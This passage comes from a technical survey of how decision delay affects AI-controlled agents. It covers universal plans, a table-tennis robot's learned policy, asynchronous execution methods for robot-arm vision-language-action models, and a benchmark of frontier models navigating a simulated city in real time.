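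The 152 gates don't include the program's visual system, which finds blocks and reads their labels. Ginsberg had already criticised a similar solution by Nils Nilsson for relying on sensors designed for the problem. Chapman's visual operations are more general, but he admits their implementation was unrealistic because it read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Blockhead is good evidence that structure can make a plan far smaller, but it is weaker evidence about how much work it takes in total to find that structure.

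Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended stored reactions as a trade of memory for time. He described them as a cache that reduces the average time needed to choose a response. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) calculated that a world of N blocks has about Nᴺ states, while his plans grow only in proportion to N³. Going from 5 blocks to 10 multiplies Nᴺ by more than three million but N³ by only eight. The plans grow more slowly because their rules use variables, so one rule can apply to any block instead of naming each one.

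Ace's policy supports Schoppers and Chapman. A lookup table for Ace that covered only the ball's position, speed and spin in three dimensions and the positions of the eight joints would have to cover every combination of 17 numbers. With only ten levels for each number, the table would have 10¹⁷ entries and, at one byte per entry, would fill 100 million gigabytes. The policy's 4.5 million weights take up about 18 megabytes, if each weight needs four bytes. This compression is possible because a ball that arrives a centimetre higher usually needs almost the same stroke.

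Ginsberg expected some tasks to lack this kind of structure, such as chess, where moving one piece by a single square can completely change the best move. He accepted approximate universal plans for tasks such as playing a video game, where a quick reaction matters more than careful thought, and he did not object to planning in advance for all the reasonably likely situations. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from plans that only store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thinks that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accept this distinction. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much a designer can usefully store.

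A later theorem by Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, makes the limit more precise. A designer would like a universal plan to be small, to choose each action quickly, and to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. They prove that for some families of planning problems no universal plan has all three properties, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. "Small" and "quickly" here mean that size and time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They encode every 3-SAT problem of a given size as a starting situation for the same robot, so a plan with all three properties would solve all of them quickly.

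On problems of this kind, a system can be any two of small, fast and complete, but not all three. A table can be fast and complete but enormous, and an ordinary planner can be small and complete but slow. A learned policy like Ace's is small and fast, so it must sometimes fail.

### How much training replaces a second of thought

The theorem doesn't specify how much decision-time computation a designer can save through training. Andy Jones measured this for the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style players with different amounts of computation, then varied how much they searched before each move. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the computation per move to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

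If the same rate holds over two tenfold increases in training, a player with 100 times as much training can search 225 times less. A 4.5-second decision would then take 20 milliseconds. The training is done only once, while the agent saves time on every move. But Jones used boards of at most nine by nine cells, and the players trained on the same game they later played.

Chess, which Ginsberg thought unsuitable for stored responses, offers a larger test. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had the chess program Stockfish score about 15 billion moves, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. The network plays the move with the highest predicted score, without searching through possible replies. It reached a grandmaster-level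 rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

Chess therefore has much more structure than Ginsberg's example suggests. But the network's rating against other programs was only 2299. One plausible reason is that programs are better than people at exploiting an occasional tactical mistake, which a search might have caught. The network's input also includes only the current position, so it can't detect whether a move will repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. More training wouldn't fix this.

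The exchange rate also depends on how hard the problem is. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared extra training with extra computing at answer time for language models solving mathematics questions. Where a small model already had some success, extra computing at answer time could make it better than a model 14 times as large, with the same total computing. On the hardest questions, extra training helped more. A designer therefore can't assume that more computing at decision time will make up for missing training, or that Jones's rate for Hex applies to a robot.

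### Errors that are already there when the match starts

A simulator can reproduce the fixed rules of Hex and chess exactly, but Ace's simulator has to approximate how a real ball flies and bounces. After Ace played stronger opponents, Sony AI discovered that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so simulated balls dropped sooner than real ones. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said some returns of extreme smashes landed on the table in simulation but flew too far in reality.

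Small errors can lose a point. Mukai and colleagues calculate that, for a ball hit from two metres behind the net, an error of 0.003 radians (about a sixth of a degree) moves the landing point by 10 centimetres.

An error of this kind is in the policy before the match begins, and more time to decide wouldn't remove it. A slow planner using the same physics would choose the same bad stroke. Further training in the faulty simulator wouldn't help either, because it would fit the policy more closely to the wrong physics. The designers need real-world measurements to find the mistake, and Sony AI used match data to correct its physics models.

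A policy can also face situations that were missing from its training, although it can handle some of them. Ace responded well to balls that had bounced off the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. Professional players' shots were harder to cover in training. Sony AI says Ace has to play progressively stronger opponents to collect examples of their play. Sony AI added these examples to the training before the 2026 matches.

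Some surprises call for a different kind of action. Ginsberg extends an example from Schoppers in which someone is stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them. An agent following a universal plan might keep putting the first block back, whereas a person would soon carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in another room. Chapman concedes that Pengi, a program he designed with Phil Agre, cannot recognize certain kinds of new situations, but he hopes that later systems could learn from practice.

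Nilsson suggested that a stored plan could include "plan" as one of its actions, so that the agent starts a slower planner when it has no good response. Ginsberg pointed out that the stored plan must then mark the situations that need the planner. A policy that responds confidently but wrongly to an unfamiliar situation won't call the planner. Even if it did, the planner would need time, and Ace has at most a quarter of a second for many shots.

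When Ace plays a bad stroke, it loses one point and the next rally starts from a fresh serve. The designers can use the failed shot to improve the training, so they could find many of Ace's errors by letting it play and lose. If a machine's first failure may kill someone, its designers have to find such errors in simulation or under supervision, or provide a fallback action that still works when the policy is wrong.

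## Robot arms that compute the next plan while moving

Ace can respond within about 20 milliseconds because its policy is small and has only one job. A robot arm that follows verbal instructions needs a much larger network. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA with 4.7 billion weights, about a thousand times as many as Ace's policy. Each computation takes 80 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card, and a VLA can take more than 200 milliseconds on slower hardware or over a slow connection. The arm can stop during this time or continue with its old plan, but either choice can make it miss a moving object.

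### From camera image to movement

A typical VLA has two parts. A vision-language model processes the camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". A second network, the action expert, uses the result to produce an action chunk. Many action experts use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a usable sequence of movements. Xiaomi's model uses five steps, and each one adds to the delay.

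The delay also depends on where the model runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for one VLA, π0, ranging from 3 milliseconds on a data-centre processor with no network in between to 273 milliseconds over a mobile connection to a slow cloud server. The model may account for only part of the delay. On a two-armed robot used in *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the VLA took about 99 milliseconds, communication with a remote computer about 40, and data processing and logging another 30.

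A robot usually carries out only the first part of each chunk before it switches to a newer one. If it uses more of the chunk, its movements are more consistent and it needs fewer computations, but it can't respond as soon to new images.

### Stopping to think or moving on the old plan

*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to schedule the computation. In synchronous execution, the robot takes an image, holds still until the new chunk of actions is ready, and then carries out the chunk's first H actions. In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving on the old chunk while it computes the next one. A "lazy" asynchronous robot starts computing just early enough that the new chunk is ready when the robot finishes H actions from the old one. A "continuous" one starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends.

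The table shows what each robot does after taking an image at time zero. Each action lasts 50 milliseconds, the computation takes 100 milliseconds, a chunk contains ten actions, and H is 5 for the stop-and-wait and lazy robots.

| Time after the image | Stop-and-wait | Lazy | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 ms | Holds still | Finishes the old chunk | Continues the old chunk |
| 100–200 ms | Actions 1 and 2 | Actions 3 and 4 | Actions 3 and 4 |
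| 200–300 ms | Actions 3 and 4 | Actions 5 and 6 | Actions 3 and 4 of a newer chunk |
| 300–350 ms | Action 5 | Action 7 | Action 3 of an even newer chunk |
| Computations per second | 2.9 | 4 | 10 |

The two moving robots skip actions 1 and 2 because the time for those actions has passed. Carrying them out would repeat motion the robots had already made.

Let L be the delay measured in steps, and let staleness be the age of the image behind an action. In stop-and-wait and lazy execution, the first action begins L steps after the image and the last begins L + H − 1 steps after it, so the average staleness is

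(H − 1)/2 + L

With H = 5 and L = 2, this is 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds. The lazy robot avoids the pauses, but its observations are just as old. For the continuous robot, H equals L, so the formula becomes (3L − 1)/2, which is 2.5 steps, or 125 milliseconds. It acts on more recent images but needs two and a half times as many computations as the lazy robot.

The formula gives the average, but a sudden change may come at the worst moment. If something moves just after a stop-and-wait robot has taken its image, the robot finishes that computation, carries out all H actions and computes again before it reacts. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculate this delay in *VLASH* for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, when it carries out half a second of each chunk. On a fast processor, one computation takes 23 milliseconds, but the robot may take 546 milliseconds to react. Computing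 continuously cuts this to 46 milliseconds. Most of the 546 milliseconds is spent following a plan without checking it, so a faster processor alone would hardly help.

### Moving plates, baskets and drawers

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of delay in a simulator where each task's target moved around a closed path. The robot had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, grasp a bowl carried by a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. They used nine target speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 metres per second, delays from 0 to 250 milliseconds, and three VLAs: π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2. Each success rate comes from 200 trials, so chance could shift it by up to about 7 percentage points either way.

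With π0.5 and a target moving at 0.1 metres per second, a stop-and-wait robot with no delay set the bowl down successfully in 71.5 per cent of trials. A delay of 100 milliseconds reduced this to 40.5 per cent. The same delay reduced grasping success less, from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent. When targets were nearly still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points. The robots could retry within a limit of 600 actions, and time spent waiting didn't count towards that limit, so the losses don't simply come from running out of time.

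One cause is stale observations. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. If the robot's observations are 200 milliseconds older, a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second has travelled an extra 2 centimetres, two thirds of the permitted error. The basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide, so the same displacement is only about a third of the distance from its centre to its edge.

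Pauses are the other cause. The VLAs learned from demonstrations with stationary objects and move the hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target moves. In the basket task, 200-millisecond pauses lowered π0.5's average approach speed by 34 per cent, and the hand fell behind the basket. Pauses also make it hard to keep hold of a drawer as it moves away.

Comparing stop-and-wait with lazy execution separates the effect of pauses from that of old images, because the images are equally old in both. In the basket task, with a delay of 200 milliseconds and a target speed of 0.1 metres per second, switching to lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent and MolmoAct2's from 57 to 92 per cent. Pauses therefore caused most of the drop in success for these two models in this task.

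Setting down a bowl also requires fresh images. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, continuous execution lowers the average staleness to 50 milliseconds, while a stop-and-wait robot with no delay averages 100. At a plate speed of 0.125 metres per second, continuous execution raised π0.5's success rate from 51.5 to 70.0 per cent. A robot that updates its plan often can therefore do better than one that computes instantly but follows each plan for longer.

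This advantage disappears as the delay grows. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, the average staleness is 275 milliseconds for continuous execution and 300 for lazy execution. Neither method reliably restored π0.5's original success at grasping or setting down. Moving during the computation could also lower the success rate on the fastest targets. At 0.2 metres per second, the stop-and-wait robot grasped the bowl and put it on the plate in 32 per cent of trials, compared with 24 for lazy and 27.5 for continuous execution.

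### Treating delay as extra speed

A delay makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues use this similarity to predict success. Let S₀(v) be the success rate at target speed v for a stop-and-wait robot with no delay. For another schedule or delay X, they estimate

S(v) ≈ S₀(λv)

λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + bI/H

Here s is the average staleness under X, and s₀ is the average staleness without delay. I is the number of steps the robot pauses for every H actions. a and b measure how much staleness and pauses, respectively, hurt a particular VLA on a particular task.

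For π0.5 setting down a bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A stop-and-wait robot with a 100-millisecond delay has s = 4, s₀ = 2, I = 2 and H = 5, so λ is 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is therefore about as difficult as one moving at 0.146 metres per second without delay. For grasping with the same delay, a is 0.23 and b is 0.07, so λ is only 1.26.

When Wen and colleagues fitted the model to delays of 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds and predicted the results at 50, 150 and 250, the typical error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Random variation between trials would produce an error of about 4 points even if the model were correct. The model doesn't work well for GR00T, because that VLA often fails when an object's starting position changes, and faster computation would not correct those failures. Even with no delay, GR00T dropped the package into a nearly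 still basket in only 52 per cent of trials, compared with about 97 per cent when objects start in the simulator's standard positions.

Designers can use the model to choose a schedule for their hardware. For a plate moving at 0.075 metres per second, Wen and colleagues compared how π0.5 performed with the delays of several computers, using the best schedule for each. It succeeded in 95 per cent of trials with a delay of 38 milliseconds, typical of a nearby graphics card reached over Wi-Fi, but in only 41.5 per cent with a delay of 218 milliseconds, typical of a slow cloud connection. Since π0.5 and the task were the same in both cases, the robot's reliability depended largely on the location of its computer.

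They also tested the pattern on a real arm with MolmoAct2, using delays from 267 to 467 milliseconds. Moving targets travelled once along a straight 30-centimetre path. When the targets stood still, the arm succeeded in every trial at every delay. When it had to drop a bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second, with a 267-millisecond delay, it succeeded in two of five trials with stop-and-wait execution, four with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution. Five trials per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with the simulation.

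### Joining the new chunk to the old one

An asynchronous robot can jerk when it switches from one chunk of actions to the next. Because the action expert starts from random numbers, it may produce a different plan even if nothing in the scene has changed. The arm might approach a cup from the left under the old chunk and from the right under the new one, and switching halfway could knock the cup over.

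Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, prevent this with a method called real-time chunking. It has four steps:

1. The software predicts the next delay from recent ones.
2. It freezes the old actions that the robot will carry out during that delay and makes them the start of the new chunk.
3. At each refinement step, it steers the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the frozen part. Actions soon after the frozen part stay fairly close to the old plan, while later ones can change more.
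4. When the computation ends, the robot switches to the first action after the frozen part.

Barrier-constrained guidance works with an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) and needs no new training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, tested it on Kinetix, a set of simulated two-dimensional tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. With a delay of four steps, its success rate was 61.4 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for plain asynchronous execution.

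The steering takes computing time, which adds to the delay it is meant to remedy. Tang and colleagues measured an increase in delay from 23 to 48 milliseconds for π0.5 on a fast processor. Agouzoul found an increase of only 16 per cent for SmolVLA, a smaller VLA that spends most of its computing on images.

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, move this work into training. They simulate a delay by giving the network the first few correct actions of a chunk and training it to predict only the rest. During use, the network receives the frozen actions in the same way and needs no extra steering. In their tests, this version did better than the original at longer simulated delays and equally well on real robots. However, designers have to anticipate the range of delays. The method also enforces only the frozen actions and doesn't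 pull the following ones towards the old plan, a feature that *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores.

A network trained on frozen actions can learn to copy them and make little use of the camera images, because consecutive actions are usually similar. The robot then moves smoothly but is less responsive. Xiaomi's engineers reduce this risk by letting only the next few actions depend on the frozen ones. The network must compute later actions from the images, the instruction and the position of the arm.

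### Forecasting the arm and the scene

Real-time chunking makes the new plan fit the old one, but the plan still starts from an outdated picture of the world. VLASH, the method by Tang and colleagues, corrects part of that picture. The software already has the list of actions the arm will carry out during the delay, so it can add them to the current position:

future position = current position + action 1 + action 2

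The VLA then receives the latest image and the arm's future position, and plans from that position. Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs make little use of the position they receive, so the researchers trained the network further on examples that pair the same image with several later positions and the matching actions for each position.

VLASH succeeded in 81.7 per cent of Kinetix trials with a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2 per cent for plain asynchronous execution. Tang and colleagues also had π0.5 play table tennis against a person. It returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with stop-and-wait, plain asynchronous execution or real-time chunking. Returning about half the serves is far below Ace's level, but π0.5 also does general tasks such as sorting cubes and folding clothes. In a game of hitting targets that light up at random, the average score was 28.8 with VLASH,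 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with stop-and-wait.

VLASH doesn't update the image, but FutureRTC, by Jiang and colleagues, adds a small network that forecasts what the cameras will show when the next chunk begins. The network predicts the VLA's internal compressed description of the image, because forecasting every pixel would take longer. It uses the planned actions to estimate where the visible parts of the arm will move, then shifts the description to match and fills in areas the arm will uncover. Another small network corrects the arm's forecast position, because a real arm never follows its commands exactly. The scene forecast adds about 3 milliseconds of computation, and the VLA stays unchanged.

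Jiang and colleagues compared the methods with π0.5 on LIBERO, the simulated household tasks on which Wen and colleagues built their benchmark. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Method | Delay of 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous | 89.5 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.3 |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| Training-time version | 89.4 | 84.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
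| VLASH | 88.0 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| FutureRTC | 94.2 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 |

Wen and colleagues' experiments ran at 20 steps per second, so the longest delay was one second. FutureRTC lost less than 6 points between the shortest and longest delays, while the older methods lost 14 to 16. It also had the highest success rates on a real robot that stacked plates, folded a towel and hung cups.

In these household tasks, however, objects generally stay where they are until the robot touches them. Almost everything that changes in the image during the delay is the arm itself, and the software already has the arm's planned actions. Those actions don't include other movement, such as a person's hand reaching for the same cup. FutureRTC also did well in the faster scenes of Kinetix, losing only 3 points at a delay of four steps, but those scenes follow the same simulated physics as its training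 examples. The results don't show that it could make robots succeed at the precise tasks on moving targets that Wen and colleagues' robots failed with a 200-millisecond delay.

### Four remedies under the same conditions

Developers usually test a new method in their own software and choose the settings for the methods they compare it with. In May 2026, Agouzoul therefore tested four remedies in the same software: real-time chunking, its training-time version, VLASH and A2C2. In A2C2, a small additional network adjusts every action using the latest image while the VLA computes the next chunk. This network works much like a reactive layer, but it corrects the slow planner's actions rather than replacing them.

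On Kinetix, A2C2 still solved more than 90 per cent of tasks at a delay of eight steps, while plain asynchronous execution solved fewer than 40 per cent. On LIBERO with SmolVLA, the best method depended on the delay.

| Method | Success without delay | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Training-time version | 57–60% | 25–33% |
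| VLASH, trained for long delays | 57–61% | about 56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

VLASH had an unfair advantage in this test because the software gave it the arm's true future positions instead of estimates. Agouzoul treats VLASH's score as an upper limit. To make its fresh corrections, A2C2 needed 75 per cent more computation per chunk on LIBERO than plain execution did.

These losses are much larger than those Jiang and colleagues found. With SmolVLA and a delay of 20 steps, their plain asynchronous robot succeeded in 56.2 per cent of trials. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. Agouzoul's robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, so it had none to spare if it skipped those whose time had passed, while Jiang's replanned after 25. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the benchmark, VLA and delay are nominally the same.

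### A constraint that keeps plans consistent, not safe

Yu and colleagues also propose FreeBar, a method of joining chunks that needs less computation. At each refinement step, it measures how far the new chunk is from the old one and calculates a correction with a simple formula. The permitted difference shrinks with each step and is smallest for the earliest actions. On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, FreeBar succeeded in 68.3 per cent of trials, about 7 percentage points more than real-time chunking, and cut the computing time per chunk by more than 45 per cent.

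The formula comes from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine away from dangerous states. FreeBar's barrier limits only the difference between two plans. It contains no information about obstacles, people or gripper force, and Yu and colleagues say that their mathematics does not formally guarantee that the difference stays within the limit. If the old chunk would push a glass off the table, keeping the new chunk close to it may delay the correction.

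Freezing actions or forecasting the arm's own position also leaves a period when the arm can't respond to a surprise. If the delay is 200 milliseconds and each computation starts as soon as the last one ends, up to 400 milliseconds can pass before the arm responds to a hand that suddenly appears. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time. To stop sooner, it needs a separate reactive layer with its own sensors, or a correction network such as A2C2 that has learned to stop for hands.

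### When faster steps make a task slower

Designers can also shorten the delay itself, by storing a network's weights less precisely, removing parts of it or using fewer refinement steps. These changes usually make its actions a little worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, point out that a faster computation may then lengthen the whole task. For a stop-and-wait robot, the total time is

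T = N(αT_inf + nT_act)

where N is the number of chunks the task takes, T_inf the original computing time, n the number of actions per chunk and T_act the time per action. The factor α is 1 for the original network and smaller for a faster one. Worse actions increase N, because the arm takes detours and has to repeat failed grasps.

As an invented example, suppose that T_inf is 200 milliseconds and each chunk contains ten actions of 50 milliseconds each. With the original network, a task that takes 30 chunks lasts 21 seconds. If a network twice as fast needs 33 chunks, the task lasts 19.8 seconds. If a network four times as fast needs 40 chunks, the task lasts 22 seconds. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in three of the four combinations of model and task they tested, where a moderate speed-up shortened the task but a stronger one lengthened it. In the other combination, every speed-up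 made the task slower.

When targets move, a faster but less accurate network can succeed more often because it acts on more recent images. Wang and colleagues measured how long small policies took to run on a low-power robot computer, then added those delays to simulated Kinetix tasks.

| Task | Refinement steps | Success without delay | Success with the computer's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 1 | 95% | 95% |
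| Catcher | 5 | 97% | 50% |
| Cheetah | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Cheetah | 5 | 90% | 84% |

In the catching task, four additional refinement steps added 2 points when computing took no time, but subtracted 45 when it did. In the cheetah task, the additional steps were worthwhile despite the delay. The best number of steps also depends on the hardware, since a faster computer leaves time for more. The toy model in the first section has the same trade-off, but here the designer has to find the best number of steps by experiment for each task and computer.

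A robot can also save time by moving faster. VLAs tend to copy the cautious pace of the people who recorded the demonstrations. When Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, combined an existing speed-up method with asynchronous execution, π0.5's success fell from 45 of 50 trials to 20. The method advanced through the plan faster than the arm covered the planned distance, so each new chunk started from the wrong place. Success rose to 47 of 50 when Chen added up the planned movements exactly. Chen's complete method also slows the arm to its normal pace while the gripper opens or closes. In simulation, π0.5 successfully completed 33 per cent more tasks per unit of time with this method than with the best existing alternative, and SmolVLA completed 104 per cent more. On moving targets, the method did about as well as ordinary asynchronous execution at normal speed.

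Chen also derives how far a faster robot's success rate can fall before it completes fewer tasks per hour than a slower one. Suppose that an arm succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts, and that a success takes 200 steps and a failure 400. If a faster version takes 120 steps for a success and still 400 for a failure, it completes more tasks per hour as long as its success rate stays above 80 per cent. The calculation counts a failure only as lost time, so the required success rate may be far higher if the arm could hit someone's hand.

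## Frontier models in a simulated city that does not pause

VLAs for robot arms take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per computation, and they usually train on demonstrations of similar tasks. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from AI companies, can navigate an unfamiliar city without such training, but they take several seconds or more to choose each move. Xu and colleagues built RT-Safe, the simulated city from the first section, to measure what goes wrong during those seconds.

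### Routes, models and actions

The agent in RT-Safe has to deliver a package along pavements and crosswalks. The 36 routes cover five city maps with pedestrians, vehicles, balls, other robots and slippery patches of oil and water. Each route has a hard version with all the pedestrians and other actors, a medium one with 80 per cent of them and an easy one with 60 per cent.

At each step, the model receives an image of the street, frames from the agent's last movement, and text listing the next waypoint, the traffic rules and the results of recent actions. It then chooses one of 16 actions. Seven are moves of 1, 2 or 4 metres, six are turns, and three are waits of one to three seconds. The agent moves at 2 metres per second, so its longest move takes two seconds.

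Xu and colleagues tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6.

In real-time mode, the city keeps moving while the model computes, and the agent stands still until the whole answer arrives. The simulator counts collisions during this wait separately from those during an action. A collision with a vehicle ends the run at any time. After any other collision, the agent loses six seconds if it was acting, but there are no further consequences if it was waiting. A run counts as safe only if the agent reaches its destination without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation.

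### The same routes with the city paused

On the hard routes, every model made each trip twice, once in real time and once with the city paused while the model was deciding. This gave 288 pairs of runs.

| | City paused | City moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| – while deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
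| – while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Runs that ended in a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 |

Only two of the 288 real-time runs were completely safe. The completion rate does not reflect this, because an agent can bump into dozens of people and still deliver its package.

About 84 per cent of the real-time collisions happened while the agent was deciding. These can't happen in a paused city, so much of the twelvefold increase follows from the set-up. Collisions while the agent was acting are a better measure of decision quality, because they can happen in both modes, and they rose for all eight models. The agents made more decisions in real time, 59.7 per run against 46.4 in the paused city, but collisions while acting still rose by about half per decision. Stale observations would cause such a rise.

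Pausing the city also changed which model looked safest. Inkling had the fewest collisions per run in the paused city (1.22), and Fable had the fewest in real time (18.94). Grok went from third fewest in the paused city to the most in real time (78.36).

Vehicle collisions, the only contact that RT-Safe treats as irreversible, caused every failed run in this comparison. They were no more common in real time. All 17 real-time collisions involved a vehicle that the simulator releases after the agent enters a crossing against the signal. The vehicle starts 3 to 9 metres away and travels at 4.5 metres per second, so it arrives within two seconds. The fastest model averaged 5.2 seconds per decision, so an agent that stepped onto the crossing by mistake usually had no time for another decision. About a third of the vehicles released this way hit the agent.

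### The effect of more reasoning

Users can set how much these models reason before they answer. Xu and colleagues ran the hard routes in real time at three settings for each model. Going from the default to the highest setting reduced average collisions while acting from 6.4 to 5.9, but raised average collisions while deciding from 34.3 to 56.1. Completion barely changed, and no run was completely safe.

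The averages hide large differences between models. For the three models below, the middle setting is the default.

| Model | Reasoning | Time per decision | Collisions while deciding | Collisions while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Lowest | 3.5 s | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet | Middle | 5.2 s | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Sonnet | Highest | 24.2 s | 44.7 | 1.8 |
| Fable | Lowest | 2.8 s | 19.3 | 6.0 |
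| Fable | Middle | 5.8 s | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Fable | Highest | 51.9 s | 60.7 | 4.2 |
| Astra | Lowest | 6.4 s | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Astra | Middle | 7.7 s | 21.8 | 8.0 |
| Astra | Highest | 14.6 s | 34.8 | 17.0 |

Sonnet shows the trade-off most clearly. It often moved into people when it reasoned little. With a lot of reasoning it rarely did, but it stood in the crowd for much longer, so it had the fewest collisions overall at the middle setting. The same was true of Fable and Sol. Fable's highest setting added 46 seconds to each decision but moved the agent only 19 centimetres further per decision.

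The other five models had the fewest collisions at their lowest setting. Astra is unusual because its collisions while acting also rose with more reasoning. Its images were older by the time it moved, which may have outweighed any improvement in its choices, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Vehicle collisions, by contrast, became less common at higher settings. They ended 26 of 288 runs at the lowest settings, 17 at the middle ones and 14 at the highest. Chance could explain part of the difference because the numbers are small, but the drop suggests that more reasoning may prevent some irreversible errors even while it increases minor ones. The best setting therefore depends on how much worse a designer considers being hit by a car than brushing against a pedestrian. Xu and colleagues' safety score counts one traffic violation as much as ten collisions, a weight they did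 not calibrate against real injuries. By this score, every model did worse at the highest setting than at the middle one.

### Total thinking time

When results are averaged over the three difficulty levels, the time per decision explains 78.4 per cent of the variation in collisions across the eight models. Multiplying that time by the number of decisions gives a rough total thinking time per run, which explains 93.4 per cent.

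Inkling took 26.0 seconds per decision and Astra took 6.6, but they had about the same number of collisions per run (21.9 and 22.4). This is partly because Inkling chose the 4-metre moves much more often and needed only 38.5 decisions per run, compared with 51.7 for Astra. But Inkling still spent about 17 minutes thinking per run and Astra less than 6, so Inkling had fewer collisions than its total thinking time would predict. Grok spent about 41 minutes and had 59.5 collisions.

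With only eight models, the correlation can't establish a cause. It also partly results from how RT-Safe is calculated, since an agent that spends longer standing among moving people will be hit more often whatever it decides.

### How far the results reach

The number of collisions while the agent is deciding probably overstates the danger. The pedestrians follow scripts and may walk into a waiting agent that a real person would step around, and the simulator can count one long contact as several collisions. But even without these collisions, the number that occur while the agent is acting nearly doubles in real time. So delay does make the agent less safe, although the twelvefold increase is a poor estimate of the extra risk on a real pavement.

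The instructions also differed between the two modes. In real time, the prompt warned models that long reasoning and long moves increase the risk, and the share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7 to 15.2 per cent. Shorter moves require more stops, and the agent gets hit while it stops to think, so the warning may have increased collisions. If the agents had made only as many decisions as in the paused city, with the same number of collisions per decision, they would have had about 27 collisions while deciding instead of 34. The prompt seems to explain only a small part of the increase.

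The measured times include the network and the providers' servers, so they don't measure how quickly a model would run on a dedicated computer. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) attributes part of the variation in Astra's completion times in tests on real robot arms to network delays and repeated requests. Faster servers would reduce the collisions and might change the ranking of the models, but the trade-off would remain as long as people can move farther while a model reasons for longer.

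RT-Safe has no reactive layer either, so its results apply to a frontier model that controls a robot by itself. An automatic brake could prevent some of the collisions that happen while the agent is acting, but it would do little for an agent that is already standing still. That agent would need a reactive layer that can move it out of the way.

RT-Safe is a simulation, so its collision counts can't be used as accident rates for real streets. The comparison between the two modes is more reliable because both use the same simulated people and physics. Small differences between models are less reliable. When Xu and colleagues repeated eight routes with different pedestrians and traffic, DeepSeek's average had a mean of 55.1 collisions and a standard deviation of 19.3.

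A separate benchmark gave a similar result. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, November 2026) reports that Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving elements when the simulation waited for it and 17 when it didn't.

### A fighting game with a limit on useful speed

Deciding faster stops helping at some point. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small language models play Street Fighter against each other. A character's action takes about 200 milliseconds, so the game can't use decisions that arrive more often than that.

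Storing some layers of a 3-billion-weight model with 4 bits per number instead of 8 sped it up but made its answers less accurate. Each version played 40 matches against the original 16-bit model, which took 349 milliseconds per decision.

| Layers stored with 4 bits | Time per decision | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

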